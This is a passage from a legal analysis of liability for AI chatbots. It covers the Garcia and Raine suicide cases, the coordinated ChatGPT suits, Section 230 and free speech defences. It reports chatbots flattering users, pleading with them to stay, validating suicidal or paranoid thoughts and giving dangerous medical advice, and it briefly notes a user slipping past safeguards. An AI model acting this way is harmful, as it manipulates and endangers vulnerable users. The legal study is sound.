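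Of the three invented claimants, the boy on the companion app has by far the most to gain from K.G.M.'s case. He complains of compulsive use, and some features of his app, such as notifications and weak limits on time, closely resemble those in K.G.M.'s case. K.G.M. won by arguing that the content did not matter. That argument does not help the man with the medicines, whose whole complaint is about a false statement, or the nurse, whose whole complaint is about a ranking, because both concern content.

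Even the boy's case differs from the Instagram trial, where the jury could judge how often the app sent notifications without reading any of them. An AI companion's message begging a boy not to leave affects him through its words, so a jury told to ignore those words would have little to judge.

The jurors in K.G.M.'s trial had to disregard content because other users had written it, but a chatbot's replies come from the company's own system, so a judge might let jurors consider them. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* raises the question of whether features that generate new output could lose both Section 230 immunity and free speech protection. If they do, a plaintiff's lawyers could read the whole conversation to the jury, which would be much stronger evidence than testimony about scrolling. But the company would have a stronger reason than YouTube had to call the claim an attack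 on its speech, because the claim would be about what the chatbot wrote.

Motive may also be harder to prove against AI companies. The social media claimants could simply argue that every extra minute of a child's attention brings in more advertising money. A similar argument fits a companion app that sends messages pleading with users to stay, but not a chatbot that charges a flat monthly fee and costs its owner money with every reply. OpenAI's April 2025 update, which made its chatbot flatter users, looks more like a training mistake than an attempt to addict them. Weak evidence of motive would matter most for punitive damages, which in K.G.M.'s case rested on conscious disregard for children's safety.

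The evidence on compulsive use is also much thinner for chatbots. K.G.M. had used the platforms since early childhood, and her lawyers could show the jury years of internal discussion about their effects. The randomised trials of chatbots lasted about a month at most and linked a warmer design to attachment, but not to illness. Social media's infinite scroll and autoplay remove the points where a person might stop, whereas a chatbot normally waits for the user to type. An expert like Bagot therefore could not simply rely on the social media findings and would have to show that flattery, memory or a question at the end of every reply can itself cause compulsive use.

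## Lawsuits over chatbots

The chatbot cases are at a much earlier stage than the social media ones. The best known, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, settled before trial. News coverage up to early December 2026 reports no trial date in the main group of suits against OpenAI, and no ruling on whether the claims are legally valid. The public record therefore consists largely of allegations, denials and preliminary rulings by trial judges.

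### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III downloaded Character.AI in April 2023, when he was 14. The app had an age rating of 12 and over until August 2024. The May 2025 order of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida gives the facts as his mother, Megan Garcia, alleged them. Sewell talked mostly to characters based on a television drama and came to feel he was in love with one of them. He withdrew to his bedroom, left his school basketball team and began paying $9.99 a month for the premium version. In February 2024 his parents confiscated his phone. He found it five days later, exchanged messages with the same character and took his own life.

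Sewell's therapist diagnosed him with anxiety and a mood disorder, and blamed social media. A defendant could use that diagnosis much as Meta used the silence of K.G.M.'s therapists. But the therapist did not know that Sewell used Character.AI, so the diagnosis is weak evidence that the app was harmless.

In October 2024 Garcia sued Character Technologies, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, Google, and Google's parent company Alphabet, which she later agreed to drop. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let nearly all of her claims proceed. Conway treated the app as a product for some purposes and declined at that stage to hold that its output was protected speech.

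The negligence ruling matters because a defendant ordinarily has no legal duty to prevent someone else's suicide. Florida makes an exception for those who take custody of the person, as a hospital does, but Garcia conceded that nobody at the company had physical custody of her son. Conway instead based the duty on *McCain v. Florida Power Corp.* (1992), in which the Florida Supreme Court held that a duty arises from any activity that "creates a generalized and foreseeable risk of harming others". The defendant must also be able to control the risk. Garcia had alleged that the companies knew of the dangers when they released the app, and Conway thought that was enough.

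This route may be harder in California, where most of the suits against OpenAI are pending. In *Nally*, the California Supreme Court refused to make pastoral counsellors responsible for a suicidal young man.

The defendants also attacked the warning claim, arguing that Garcia had not alleged that she usually read warnings or monitored her son's use of technology. Conway knew of no authority that required her to allege this, and let the claim proceed because Garcia had alleged that she would have kept Sewell off the app if she had known of its dangers. A claim for deceptive trade practices also survived, since characters on the app had insisted that they were real people and Garcia alleged that Sewell believed them.

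Only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress failed. According to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, Conway found that Garcia had not properly alleged outrageous conduct.

### Google as a supplier of components

Garcia needed a separate reason to hold Google liable because Google neither made nor distributed Character.AI. Under Florida law, a component maker is liable if the component itself was defective and caused the harm, or if the maker substantially participated in building the component into the finished product and that combination created the defect.

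Google denied that the app contained any of its proprietary parts. Shazeer and De Freitas had developed LaMDA, a conversational language model, while working at Google, but Google had made the underlying technology public. Conway agreed that using similar technology would not make Google a supplier. But Garcia also alleged that the founders first built Character.AI's model at Google, that Google contributed intellectual property, and that the app could not have existed without the specialised chips Google supplied through its cloud service. Conway thought this could amount to substantial participation.

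Conway also allowed a claim that Google had aided and abetted the wrong, which requires actual knowledge and substantial assistance. To show knowledge, Garcia relied on research in which Google employees had warned about such models. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the US Supreme Court had refused to hold platforms liable for giving terrorists the same service as everyone else. Conway distinguished that case on the question of assistance because Google had allegedly tailored its service to Character Technologies' needs.

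The allegation about the model fits component law naturally because the model produces the conversation. The allegation about chips is weaker because many AI companies rent similar hardware, and a cloud provider usually has no more control over how a chatbot talks than an electricity company has over what a factory makes. Google told Law360 that it "did not create, design, or manage" the app or any part of it, but no court will now decide in this case whether that is true.

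A court filing of 7 January 2026 recorded Garcia's settlement with Character Technologies, its two founders and Google, according to Clare Duffy's CNN report *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. The defendants also settled four other cases. The court dismissed Garcia's suit and gave the parties 90 days to complete the agreement or, for good cause, reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). Nobody had proved that the app was defective or that it caused Sewell's death. Calvert (2026), in *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues*, points out that settlements also leave open whether a chatbot is a product.

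### Twelve cases against OpenAI

Garcia's lawyers filed seven suits against OpenAI on 6 November 2025. A week later they asked for one judge to manage these cases and *Raine v. OpenAI*, which a California couple had brought in August. Four more cases joined before the hearing. The San Francisco Superior Court's order of 3 February 2026 in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* approved coordinating all twelve in San Francisco as Proceeding No. 5431.

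OpenAI supported coordination, but the Raines opposed it. Coordination tends to slow the case that is furthest ahead, and their case was the oldest. Judge Stephen Murphy paused all twelve cases, including any challenges to the pleadings, until a coordinating judge took over. A demurrer, California's version of a motion to dismiss, would be the usual way for OpenAI to argue that ChatGPT is not a product.

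Five of the first eight cases concern deaths, including those of a 16-year-old and a 17-year-old, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*. In the other three, the claimants survived and allege delusional disorders. In four of the death cases, the families also rely on California's criminal law against deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide. A breach of that law would help them prove negligence, but it is hard to show that a company acted deliberately when its software produced the encouragement.

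All eight lawsuits concern GPT-4o and harm in or after April 2025, so the lawyers have one set of design documents to study. They expected to question about 20 OpenAI staff, 15 experts and 25 other witnesses. The shared evidence will help show whether GPT-4o was defective, but it will help much less with causation, which each family must prove separately.

Paul Hebert, who founded a support organisation for people recovering from AI dependence, filed a related suit in May 2026. He mainly alleges dependence, whereas most earlier claimants allege psychosis, according to Tech Observer. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the campaign group Tech Justice Law and its partners filed four more suits in October, which Tech Justice Law expects to join the proceeding. Others have sued over medical advice, including a Florida pastor, as Law360 reports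 in *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine was 16 when he died in April 2025. He had started using ChatGPT for homework, and over time he began to confide in it. His parents blame "deliberate design choices" and allege that ChatGPT validated his most self-destructive thoughts and drew him away from his family. They also allege that OpenAI's monitoring system flagged more than 200 mentions of suicide by Adam, while ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times (Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*).

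The Raines plead strict liability and negligence, each for defective design and failure to warn, along with unfair business practices and wrongful death. The lawyers who sought coordination listed the design choices that the first eight cases share. The last column gives changes that a claimant might propose.

| Alleged choice | Kind of defect | Possible alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Memory that stores intimate details | Design | No lasting memory of personal matters, at least for minors |
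| Human mannerisms that convey empathy | Design | A plainer manner |
| Sycophancy that affirms the user's emotions | Design | Training and tests against flattery |
| Replies that press for another turn | Design | Replies that let a conversation end |
| Availability at any hour | Design | Breaks or time limits |
| Too few safeguards for vulnerable users | Design | Ending the conversation or passing the user to a person |
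| Release without reasonable safety testing | Negligent design | Longer testing before release |
| Silence about known dangers | Failure to warn | Clear warnings to users and parents |

Availability at any hour is hard to call a defect by itself, since crisis lines offer it too. Poor testing fits negligence better than strict liability because an untested model is as dangerous as an identical one that passed every test. Poor testing shows carelessness, and it may explain why a defect reached the public.

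The complaint about safeguards looks strongest. If OpenAI's system flagged Adam's messages, as his parents allege, the company could already detect the danger, and the dispute is over what it should have done next. Any different response would still have to work for people the system flags by mistake.

The sycophancy complaint is weaker in this case than in some of the others because Adam died about two weeks before OpenAI released the unusually flattering update to GPT-4o. He had been using an earlier form of the same model, so his parents cannot cite the version OpenAI restored as an example of a safer design.

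OpenAI filed its answer in November 2025. It denies that ChatGPT caused the death and points to Adam's statements that he had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before he used ChatGPT. It also argues that ChatGPT refused many of his requests and directed him to crisis lines or trusted people more than 100 times. OpenAI says he disguised his intentions to get around these safeguards, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide*.

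Both sides can use the referrals as evidence. They show that OpenAI had built a safeguard that often worked as intended. They also suggest that ChatGPT repeatedly treated Adam as a person in danger and then carried on the conversation. A jury could reasonably ask why the response never escalated, even after a hundred referrals.

OpenAI also relies on its terms of use, which require under-18s to have a parent's consent and forbid users to bypass safeguards or use ChatGPT for self-harm, according to Feedbagel's *OpenAI denies liability in teen suicide lawsuit, cites terms of use violations*. Users also agree that their use of ChatGPT is "at your sole risk", Asianet Newsable reports. Jay Edelson, the Raines' lawyer, objected that Adam had only used ChatGPT in the way OpenAI designed it to work, according to PC Gamer.

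The sole-risk clause is probably the weakest part of the defence, because the *Greenman* court refused to let manufacturers set the limits of their own liability for defective products. The argument that Adam got around the safeguards is stronger, but OpenAI's monitoring system is further evidence that the company foresaw such conversations. If a jury accepts that Adam's conduct contributed to the harm, it is more likely to reduce the damages than to reject the claim.

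OpenAI says the Raines quoted their son's chats selectively. It gave the court the full transcripts under seal, so outsiders cannot check either side's account against them.

### Violence against other people

Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself after months of conversations with ChatGPT. First County Bank, the executor of Adams's estate, brought one of the twelve coordinated cases. Emily Lyons, who administers Soelberg's estate, sued separately in federal court, alleging that ChatGPT confirmed his paranoid belief that his family was spying on him.

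OpenAI asked the federal court to dismiss or pause *Lyons v. OpenAI* because the state case largely overlapped with it. Judge Richard Seeborg refused on 13 April 2026 (Daily Journal, 2026). Federal courts may defer to a state case only in exceptional circumstances, and Seeborg saw "substantial doubt" that the state case would settle the federal one. His ruling did not address whether OpenAI was liable.

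His reasoning is still relevant to later disputes. Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* quotes him as reasoning that a design might encourage self-harm without encouraging violence towards others, and that OpenAI may have known of one risk but not the other. One estate could therefore win and the other lose over the same conversations. A state judge and a federal judge may also both have to decide whether ChatGPT is a product, and they could disagree.

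In another federal suit, a woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman in the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the suit, arguing that it had no way of knowing the gunman's plans and that no warning it was obliged to give would have stopped the attack (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). No ruling appears in coverage up to early December 2026.

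*McCain* could matter here, as it did for Garcia. If the general risk of encouraging violent users was foreseeable, a Florida court might find a duty even though nobody at OpenAI knew of this plan. The company's lack of knowledge would still be a strong argument against causation and against any claim that it should have alerted someone.

Early court orders can also protect people without settling liability. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI, alleging that her former boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. OpenAI had suspended his account the day before she sued. A San Francisco judge ordered the company to keep it blocked and to give her lawyers his chat logs, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*.

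### Suits by state attorneys general

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026. On 14 October the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed eight more suits, each in its own state's courts. Bernard and Hendrix point out that the eight suits share outside lawyers and long identical passages.

The states mainly allege that OpenAI told the public, and parents in particular, that its products were safe when they were not. They say the products encouraged suicide and violence, gave dangerous medical advice, and reinforced delusions. They also accuse the company of using flattery and imitating human emotion to make users dependent, and of collecting children's data without proper consent. Iowa adds a separate claim about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own.

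This strategy is close to the one New Mexico used against Meta. With it, the states don't have to prove most of the five points of a product liability claim, but families who want compensation still need their own cases. Those families may benefit from any internal documents the states obtain.

Nine state courts could also reach different results on nearly the same facts. That would give OpenAI a reason to settle with the states together, as Meta did with most of them.

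### Who can be sued

OpenAI is the simplest defendant because it makes both the model and the app. Claimants name several companies with similar names because of OpenAI's corporate structure. Many other chatbots run on a separate company's model, so the claimant has to decide whom to blame.

If the fifteen-year-old's companion app ran on a general-purpose model rented from another company, the app's developer would be the obvious defendant, because it chose to send pleading messages when users log off. To hold the model's maker liable, the teenager would have to show that the model itself was defective, perhaps because it readily encouraged self-harm, or that its maker helped build it into the app. Conway's ruling suggests that publishing or licensing a technology is not enough for liability. A claimant still has good reason to sue the maker, because a small developer may have no money to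 pay a judgment.

Founders are harder to sue than their companies. Shazeer and De Freitas argued that the Florida court had no power over them. Garcia replied that Character Technologies was their alter ego, meaning that they dominated it so much that the law should not treat them as separate from it. She also had to show that they had misused the corporate form and that this misuse had caused the injury.

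Garcia planned to draw her evidence from the company's history, alleging that the founders had left Google to escape its safety rules. Google rehired them in August 2024 as part of a $2.7 billion licensing deal that, she alleged, left behind "a shell of a company". Conway gave Garcia 90 days to gather evidence and let the founders raise the objection again afterwards, so the judge never made a final ruling on it.

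The coordinated suits name Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as a defendant. An executive can be liable for wrongs he personally directed or took part in, but not merely for running the company. Lyons alleges that OpenAI rushed or ignored its safety procedures before releasing GPT-4o. Documents showing that Altman ordered this would greatly strengthen the claim against him.

The Raines went further and sued up to ten employees and ten investors under placeholder names until they could identify them. The claim against investors is the least promising, because shareholders normally risk only the money they put in, and that protection is one of the main purposes of a company. Google had also invested in Character Technologies, but Conway let the claims against it proceed because of the technology and services it had allegedly supplied.

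## Free speech and platform immunity as defences

Character Technologies asked the court to dismiss Megan Garcia's lawsuit, arguing that the free speech guarantee in the US Constitution's First Amendment barred all her claims. A claimant who proves that the AI is a product, that it was defective and that the defect caused an injury may still lose to this defence. Section 230 can defeat a claim in the same way. A company will find it hard to use both defences at once, because Section 230 protects it from liability for other people's words, while the First Amendment most clearly protects its own.

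### What Section 230 protects

In 1995 a New York court held the online service Prodigy responsible for defamatory messages a user had posted. Prodigy had screened and edited its message boards, and the court reasoned that this made it a publisher, like a newspaper. A service that removed nothing would have been less likely to be held liable. Congress passed Section 230 the next year, partly so that companies could take down offensive material without becoming liable for whatever they missed.

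Under Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act, an online service may not "be treated as the publisher or speaker of any information provided by another". The statute counts a person or company as the provider of information if it is "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of it.

Courts grant immunity under Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act only if the defendant runs an interactive computer service, the claim treats the defendant as a publisher or speaker, and someone else provided the information.

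In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), the Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 did not bar a design claim over Snapchat's Speed Filter, which records the user's speed on a photo. Three young men had died when their car left the road at about 113 miles per hour, shortly after one of them opened the filter. Two of the families alleged that many users expected the app to reward them for reaching 100 miles per hour, and that Snap knew or should have known this. The court reasoned that a manufacturer's duty to design a reasonably safe product is separate from anything a publisher does. Snap could have met that duty "without altering the content that Snapchat's users generate".

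This is the *Lemmon* test, and it applies even though the app also carried the young man's photo. The judges noted that publishing is a cause of nearly everything such a company is involved in, so a causal link to publishing cannot be enough for the defence. But they added in a footnote that the parents could not have blamed Snap for showing their sons other users' videos of dangerous speeding, because that would have made Snap liable for someone else's content.

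### How courts divide over recommendations

A recommendation system is harder to classify because other people make the videos but the company's software decides who sees them. Two federal appeals courts have reached opposite results.

Ten-year-old Nylah Anderson died after copying a "Blackout Challenge" video that TikTok had placed on her personal feed. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), the Third Circuit majority held that Section 230 did not protect the recommendation. The judges relied on *Moody v. NetChoice*, in which the Supreme Court had described curated feeds as the platforms' own expressive products. They reasoned that if a feed is the platform's speech under the First Amendment, it is also the platform's speech under Section 230, which protects platforms only for content provided by others. They noted that TikTok might have looked more like a repository of other people's videos if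 Nylah had found the video by searching.

In *M.P. v. Meta Platforms Inc* (2025), the daughter of one of the nine people killed in the racist attack on a Charleston church claimed that Facebook's algorithm was a defective product that had radicalised the killer, Dylann Roof. The Fourth Circuit majority held that Section 230 barred the claim because she could not show the algorithm was dangerous without showing that it favoured one kind of content. The judges thought a company that automates the choice of what to show does the same work as an editor who puts the stories that sell on the front page. They also held that she had not adequately alleged that Facebook caused the murders.

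The Fourth Circuit has the better reading of the statute. A newspaper that chooses which readers' letters to print is both expressing itself and publishing other people's words. Section 230 was meant to protect that combination, because Prodigy's editing had exposed it to liability. If every editorial choice turned the result into the company's own information, a service that edits would have little protection. McBrien (2024), writing for a digital rights group that welcomed the outcome, also doubts the Third Circuit's reasoning (*In Anderson v. TikTok, the Third Circuit Applies Questionable First Amendment Reasoning*).

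The Supreme Court has not resolved the conflict. TikTok abandoned its appeal (Goldman, *Section 230 Still Works in the Fourth Circuit (For Now)*), and the justices declined to hear *M.P.* in October 2025 (Bloomberg Law, *Supreme Court Rejects Bid to Sue Meta Over Church Shooting*, 2025).

The main appellate rulings of 2026 concern a different complaint, that an app harms children by keeping them on it, whatever they are watching. In *Commonwealth v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026), the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court held that Section 230 bars only claims that both blame the company for spreading information and depend on what was wrong with that information. The state had complained of about forty types of notification, endless scrolling, posts that vanish after a day, and a deliberate delay before new posts appear, which it compared to a slot machine. None of these features depends on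 what the posts contain. Goldman, in *With Opinions Like This, Congress Doesn't Need to Repeal Section 230*, thinks the ruling severely limits the statute in Massachusetts and perhaps ends its use there. That seems overstated, because the court cited *M.P.* in support of its test, and a claim like the one in *M.P.* would still fail.

The Nevada Supreme Court (2026) also refused to stop three suits by the state against Meta. Kuhl reasoned similarly when she upheld the K.G.M. verdict.

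The Ninth Circuit left this point open for the federal social media cases in its decision of 10 August 2026. It ruled that Section 230 is "a defense to liability—not immunity from suit", as quoted in MLex's *Ninth Circuit says Section 230 can't provide Meta, TikTok immunity* (2026). A company that loses on Section 230 at an early stage therefore cannot appeal until its case ends, whereas the Massachusetts court had allowed an immediate appeal. The federal rule helps claimants because a company must risk a trial, or settle, before any higher court examines its defence.

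In August 2026 Meta asked the US Supreme Court to review the Nevada and Massachusetts decisions. In the Nevada case, Meta (2026) asked whether Section 230 bars claims over editorial decisions about how to publish other people's content, and whether the First Amendment protects those decisions.

### Whether a chatbot's answer is someone else's information

These disputes matter less for chatbots, because the company's own system writes the reply, so the company is at least partly responsible for creating it. The Ninth Circuit wrote in *Lemmon* that internet companies "remain on the hook" for content they create themselves.

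In her partial dissent in *M.P.*, Judge Rushing agreed that Facebook was only publishing when it ranked other people's posts, but she considered the message "Groups You Should Join", under which it suggested groups, to be Facebook's own. Its software had analysed the conduct of third parties, its users, and then produced a statement that none of them had made. A chatbot likewise takes in other people's writing and the user's question and produces a new sentence. The majority expressed no opinion on group suggestions because, in its view, M.P. had not alleged that Roof joined a group through one.

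During Supreme Court arguments in *Gonzalez v. Google* in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch remarked that software that generates poetry or polemics goes beyond selecting or digesting content. The remark has no legal force, but it shows how one justice was thinking.

A company could still argue that its model's output is other people's work because the model learned everything it writes from their text. But the same is true of human authors, and their books are considered their own work.

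An AI company could also argue that the user is responsible for the content. Many Character.AI users write the descriptions of their own characters, and courts do not usually treat a company as the author of what people make with a neutral tool. This argument works if a user dictates a passage and the chatbot repeats it, but it is much weaker if the user types one sad sentence and the chatbot writes the rest.

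The third argument rests on the statute's definitions, which cover providers of software that can "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content", or translate it. A chatbot that searches the web and summarises what it finds arguably does this. In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016), a federal appeals court protected Google after its software had removed spaces and changed the font in an extract from another source.

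Courts usually test such arguments by asking whether the company materially contributed to what made the content harmful. Suppose the man with the two medicines used a chatbot that searches the web. If it copied a stranger's forum post saying the combination was safe, the company would have a good Section 230 defence. If it summarised a medical page and dropped the warning, the error would be the company's own. The court in *Hardin v. PDX*, the case about the shortened drug leaflet, refused Section 230 protection on comparable facts. If the chatbot answered from its training alone, there would be no identifiable third party to blame.

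### Older cases on harmful ideas

A company that cannot use Section 230 because the words are its own will turn to the First Amendment. The amendment restrains the government, but the Supreme Court held in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964) that it also limits private lawsuits, because a court order to pay damages for speech is government action.

American courts have repeatedly refused to hold publishers liable when someone acted on a dangerous idea. *Herceg v. Hustler* (1987) concerned a 14-year-old boy who died attempting a sexual practice described in a magazine article, which had warned readers not to try it. A jury awarded damages to his mother and to the friend who discovered his body, but a federal appeals court overturned the award.

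The *Herceg* plaintiffs had gone to trial on a theory of incitement. Under the Supreme Court's test in *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the government may punish advocacy of lawless action only if the speaker aims to produce such action imminently and is likely to succeed. The appeals court did not think an article full of warnings was advocacy at all, let alone incitement.

In *James v. Meow Media*, the suit over the school shooting, the court also saw a serious First Amendment problem. The families argued that years of games and films had shaped the boy's personality, and the court thought such a gradual process was far from imminent incitement.

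According to Courthouse News, Character Technologies relied on similar cases, including suits that blamed suicides on Ozzy Osbourne's song "Suicide Solution" and on the game Dungeons & Dragons, and its lawyer argued that "the medium makes no difference". The American Enterprise Institute's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct* says a large body of precedent supported the company's motion.

If the incitement rule applies to chatbots, almost every claimant will lose. A message sent minutes before a death could meet the imminence requirement, but the claimant would also have to show that someone aimed to cause the death. No developer wants its users to die, and courts have no settled way to attribute an aim to a model.

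The precedents do not all favour publishers, however. In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), a Los Angeles radio station offered cash to the first listener to reach a disc jockey driving around the city. Two teenagers racing after him forced another car off the road, killing its driver. The Supreme Court of California upheld a verdict against the station and briefly dismissed its free speech argument. In *Rice v. Paladin* (1997), a federal appeals court let victims' families sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers. The publisher had conceded, for the purposes of the case, that it meant to help criminals. In 2019, the highest court in Massachusetts upheld the manslaughter conviction of a young woman who had pressed her boyfriend by text and phone to kill himself.

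The defendants in those three cases did more than spread a general idea. The radio station set up a race, the publisher admitted an intent to assist, and the young woman was speaking to one vulnerable person whose plans she knew. A chatbot resembles her in that it addresses a single user, who may have just told it that he is suicidal, whereas *Hustler* did not know who was reading. But the chatbot lacks the intent that helped to convict her, so the comparison supports a negligence claim only if courts go further than they did in her case.

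### *Moody* and the question of whose message it is

*Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) is the Supreme Court's main discussion of algorithms and speech. Florida and Texas had passed laws restricting how social media companies could remove or rank posts. The justices sent both cases back because the lower courts had not considered the full range of what the laws covered. But five of them agreed that a platform engages in expression when it selects and orders other people's posts according to its own standards, much like the editor of an anthology.

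The majority did not address feeds that respond only to how users behave online. Justice Amy Coney Barrett joined the majority but wrote separately about why these feeds might differ. An algorithm that simply shows each person what it predicts they will like may not convey any message from the company. She also asked whether any human being with First Amendment rights makes an expressive choice when a platform tells an AI system to remove hateful posts and leaves it to work out which posts are hateful.

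Her question is harder to answer for a chatbot than for a feed. Developers make choices that look expressive, such as writing rules for a model's tone and values, but they do not choose its individual sentences, and some sentences break the rules. OpenAI's Model Spec discourages sycophancy, so it would be odd for the company to defend a flattering reply as its intended message. A developer that had deliberately trained its model to flatter people could make that defence more plausibly, but it would probably not want to admit this to a jury.

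### The ruling in *Garcia*

Judge Conway's May 2025 order also addressed the defendants' First Amendment argument, which compared Character.AI's output to books, films and video games, all of which the amendment protects. Conway thought the comparison incomplete because the decision "turns on *how* Character AI is similar to the other mediums", not on whether it is (quoted in Briefly's *Are Character AI's chatbots protected speech?*).

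In a lawsuit over a teenager's death, the judge wrote that the defendants had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM [large language model] are speech" (Futurism). She was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech "at this stage" (AM 590 The Answer, *In lawsuit over teen's death, judge rejects arguments*).

This ruling was narrower than many headlines suggested. Conway held only that the companies had not yet persuaded her that a chatbot's output is speech. They could have tried again with evidence if the case had not settled.

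Conway accepted a second argument that helps AI companies, ruling that Character Technologies could assert its users' First Amendment right to receive the chatbots' output. The Supreme Court has protected listeners even where the speaker had no constitutional rights to rely on. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), it struck down a law that made Americans ask in writing before the post office would deliver communist propaganda from abroad, because the law violated the recipients' First Amendment rights.

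A company that relies on listeners' rights can avoid Barrett's question, because it no longer has to show that anyone meant anything by the words. But those rights don't settle how much protection the words receive. Sewell Setzer was also a listener, and the right to receive information has never included a right to receive it from a dangerous product.

### Arguments for and against protecting chatbot output

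The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free speech group, criticized the ruling in a brief arguing that Conway had broken with a tradition of applying the First Amendment to new media. The American Enterprise Institute's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) also argues that she was wrong. History supports them. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling violent video games to children. It thought the studies linking such games to aggression showed correlation at best, and the same is true of much of the research on chatbots and illness.

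The best reason to protect a chatbot's output is that if it were not speech at all, a state could forbid chatbots to criticise the governor, or order them to give an official account of an election, and users would have no First Amendment objection. Millions of people ask chatbots about politics, religion and medicine. It is hard to believe that the Constitution protects a pamphlet on these subjects but not a chatbot's answer to a question about them.

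The argument against treating AI output as protected speech is that no person chose the words and the company doesn't vouch for them. OpenAI's terms of use, for example, leave the risk with the user. A company that disowns a false statement has a weak claim that the statement is its own expression when someone sues.

Opponents of protection don't need to show that AI output isn't speech, because the law often imposes liability for words that everyone agrees are speech. A doctor who carelessly gives a patient fatal advice can be liable for malpractice even though she only talked. Fraud, threats and false advertising also consist of words. Courts are most protective of statements to the public on matters of public concern, and a private exchange in which an AI character tells a boy that it loves him is very different.

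A court could therefore hold that a chatbot's output is speech, which would stop the state from dictating its politics, and still let a family sue over what it told one child in a crisis. This position is more defensible than either company immunity or Conway's doubt about whether the words count as speech. Its weakness is that judges would have to decide when a chatbot resembles a doctor and when it resembles a book, and *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons*, the mushroom guide case, shows how reluctant they are to draw such lines.

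### Whether a design claim can leave speech alone

Claimants would prefer to avoid these defences by suing over design. This was easy in *Lemmon*, because Snap could remove the Speed Filter and users could still post the same thoughts. It is harder when the product's function is to talk, because fixing a harmful reply usually means changing its content.

First Amendment law makes a related distinction. Courts are fairly tolerant of rules that apply whatever the speech is about, and very suspicious of rules that depend on its content. The table applies this distinction to changes the lawyers for the fifteen-year-old on the companion app might ask for.

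| Proposed change | Does it depend on what the chatbot expresses? | Likely free speech objection |
|---|---|---|
| Age checks and parental controls | No | Modest, though children also have a right to receive speech |
| A pause after an hour | No | Weak |
| No messages of any kind when he logs off | No | Weak |
| No *pleading* messages when he logs off | Yes | Stronger, because someone must judge the message |
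| A regular reminder that the character is software | It adds a statement | Moderate, since courts more readily accept factual disclosures |
| Less flattery | Yes | Strong, because it concerns tone and agreement |
| No encouragement of suicide | Yes | Strong in form, but the reason for the rule is very strong too |

The changes near the top raise little difficulty, but they are the furthest from what a grieving family complains about. A pause after an hour might have helped a boy who was losing sleep, but it does not address a mother's complaint about the last message her son received. The closer a claim comes to the cause of a death, the more the jury has to judge words.

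Even apparently neutral features can count as speech. In September 2025 the Ninth Circuit mostly upheld a California law restricting addictive feeds for children, but it blocked the law's requirement that platforms hide like counts by default. The judges considered that requirement content-based and thought less restrictive means were available, according to Particle's *Ninth Circuit Largely Upholds California Law Curbing 'Addictive' Social Media Feeds*. By the same reasoning, an AI character's declaration of love would also be content.

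Calling a claim about an AI system's speech a "design" claim will not protect it from a free speech defence, because a court can look at what the jury would have to decide. A claimant does better to accept that the claim concerns speech and to keep it narrow. When a rule restricts content, the government normally has to show that the rule serves a compelling purpose and is no broader than necessary. Preventing a child's suicide is a compelling purpose. A duty to stop encouraging a user's suicide and offer help, beginning only after the user has disclosed a plan to kill himself, restricts very little other speech, provided the system can distinguish such a user from someone writing fiction about suicide.

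A general duty to make AI less agreeable would apply to conversations about politics, marriage and religion, and juries would decide after the fact how much the AI should have disagreed with the user.

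## False information: bad advice, defamation and public misinformation

When a chatbot gives a false answer, legal liability depends less on how the mistake happened than on the kind of harm it caused. A mistake can injure someone physically, lose them money, damage their reputation or mislead an electorate. Judges developed product liability for bodily injury, and it offers much less to people who suffer the other harms.

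### Medical advice and bodily injury

Scott Winters, a 55-year-old Florida pastor, began asking ChatGPT about his health in 2024, after years of feeling that doctors had dismissed his symptoms. Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026) sets out his account. In October 2024 he asked why his thigh went numb, and ChatGPT listed possible causes and told him to consult a healthcare provider. By February 2025 it was interpreting a prostate test without that advice and offering him a treatment plan. It later diagnosed dysautonomia, a disorder of the nerves that regulate functions such as blood pressure. It suggested that he stay in a recliner and treat his dizzy spells as serious only after eight to ten more. On 13 July 2025, hours after ChatGPT called a tenderness in his groin "not something dangerous", blood clots in both lungs nearly killed him. His doctors thought his immobility had probably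 caused the clots.

Bowen Wan, who was 31 and had epilepsy, took 400 milligrams of the anti-seizure drug lamotrigine a day. She was about to lose her job at Amazon and would need to interview for another, and she feared the drug was affecting her speech. In January 2026 ChatGPT gave her a schedule for stopping it in about 25 days, according to EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026). She died around 12 February, and a medical examiner gave the cause as sudden unexpected death in epilepsy. Her parents sued OpenAI in October.

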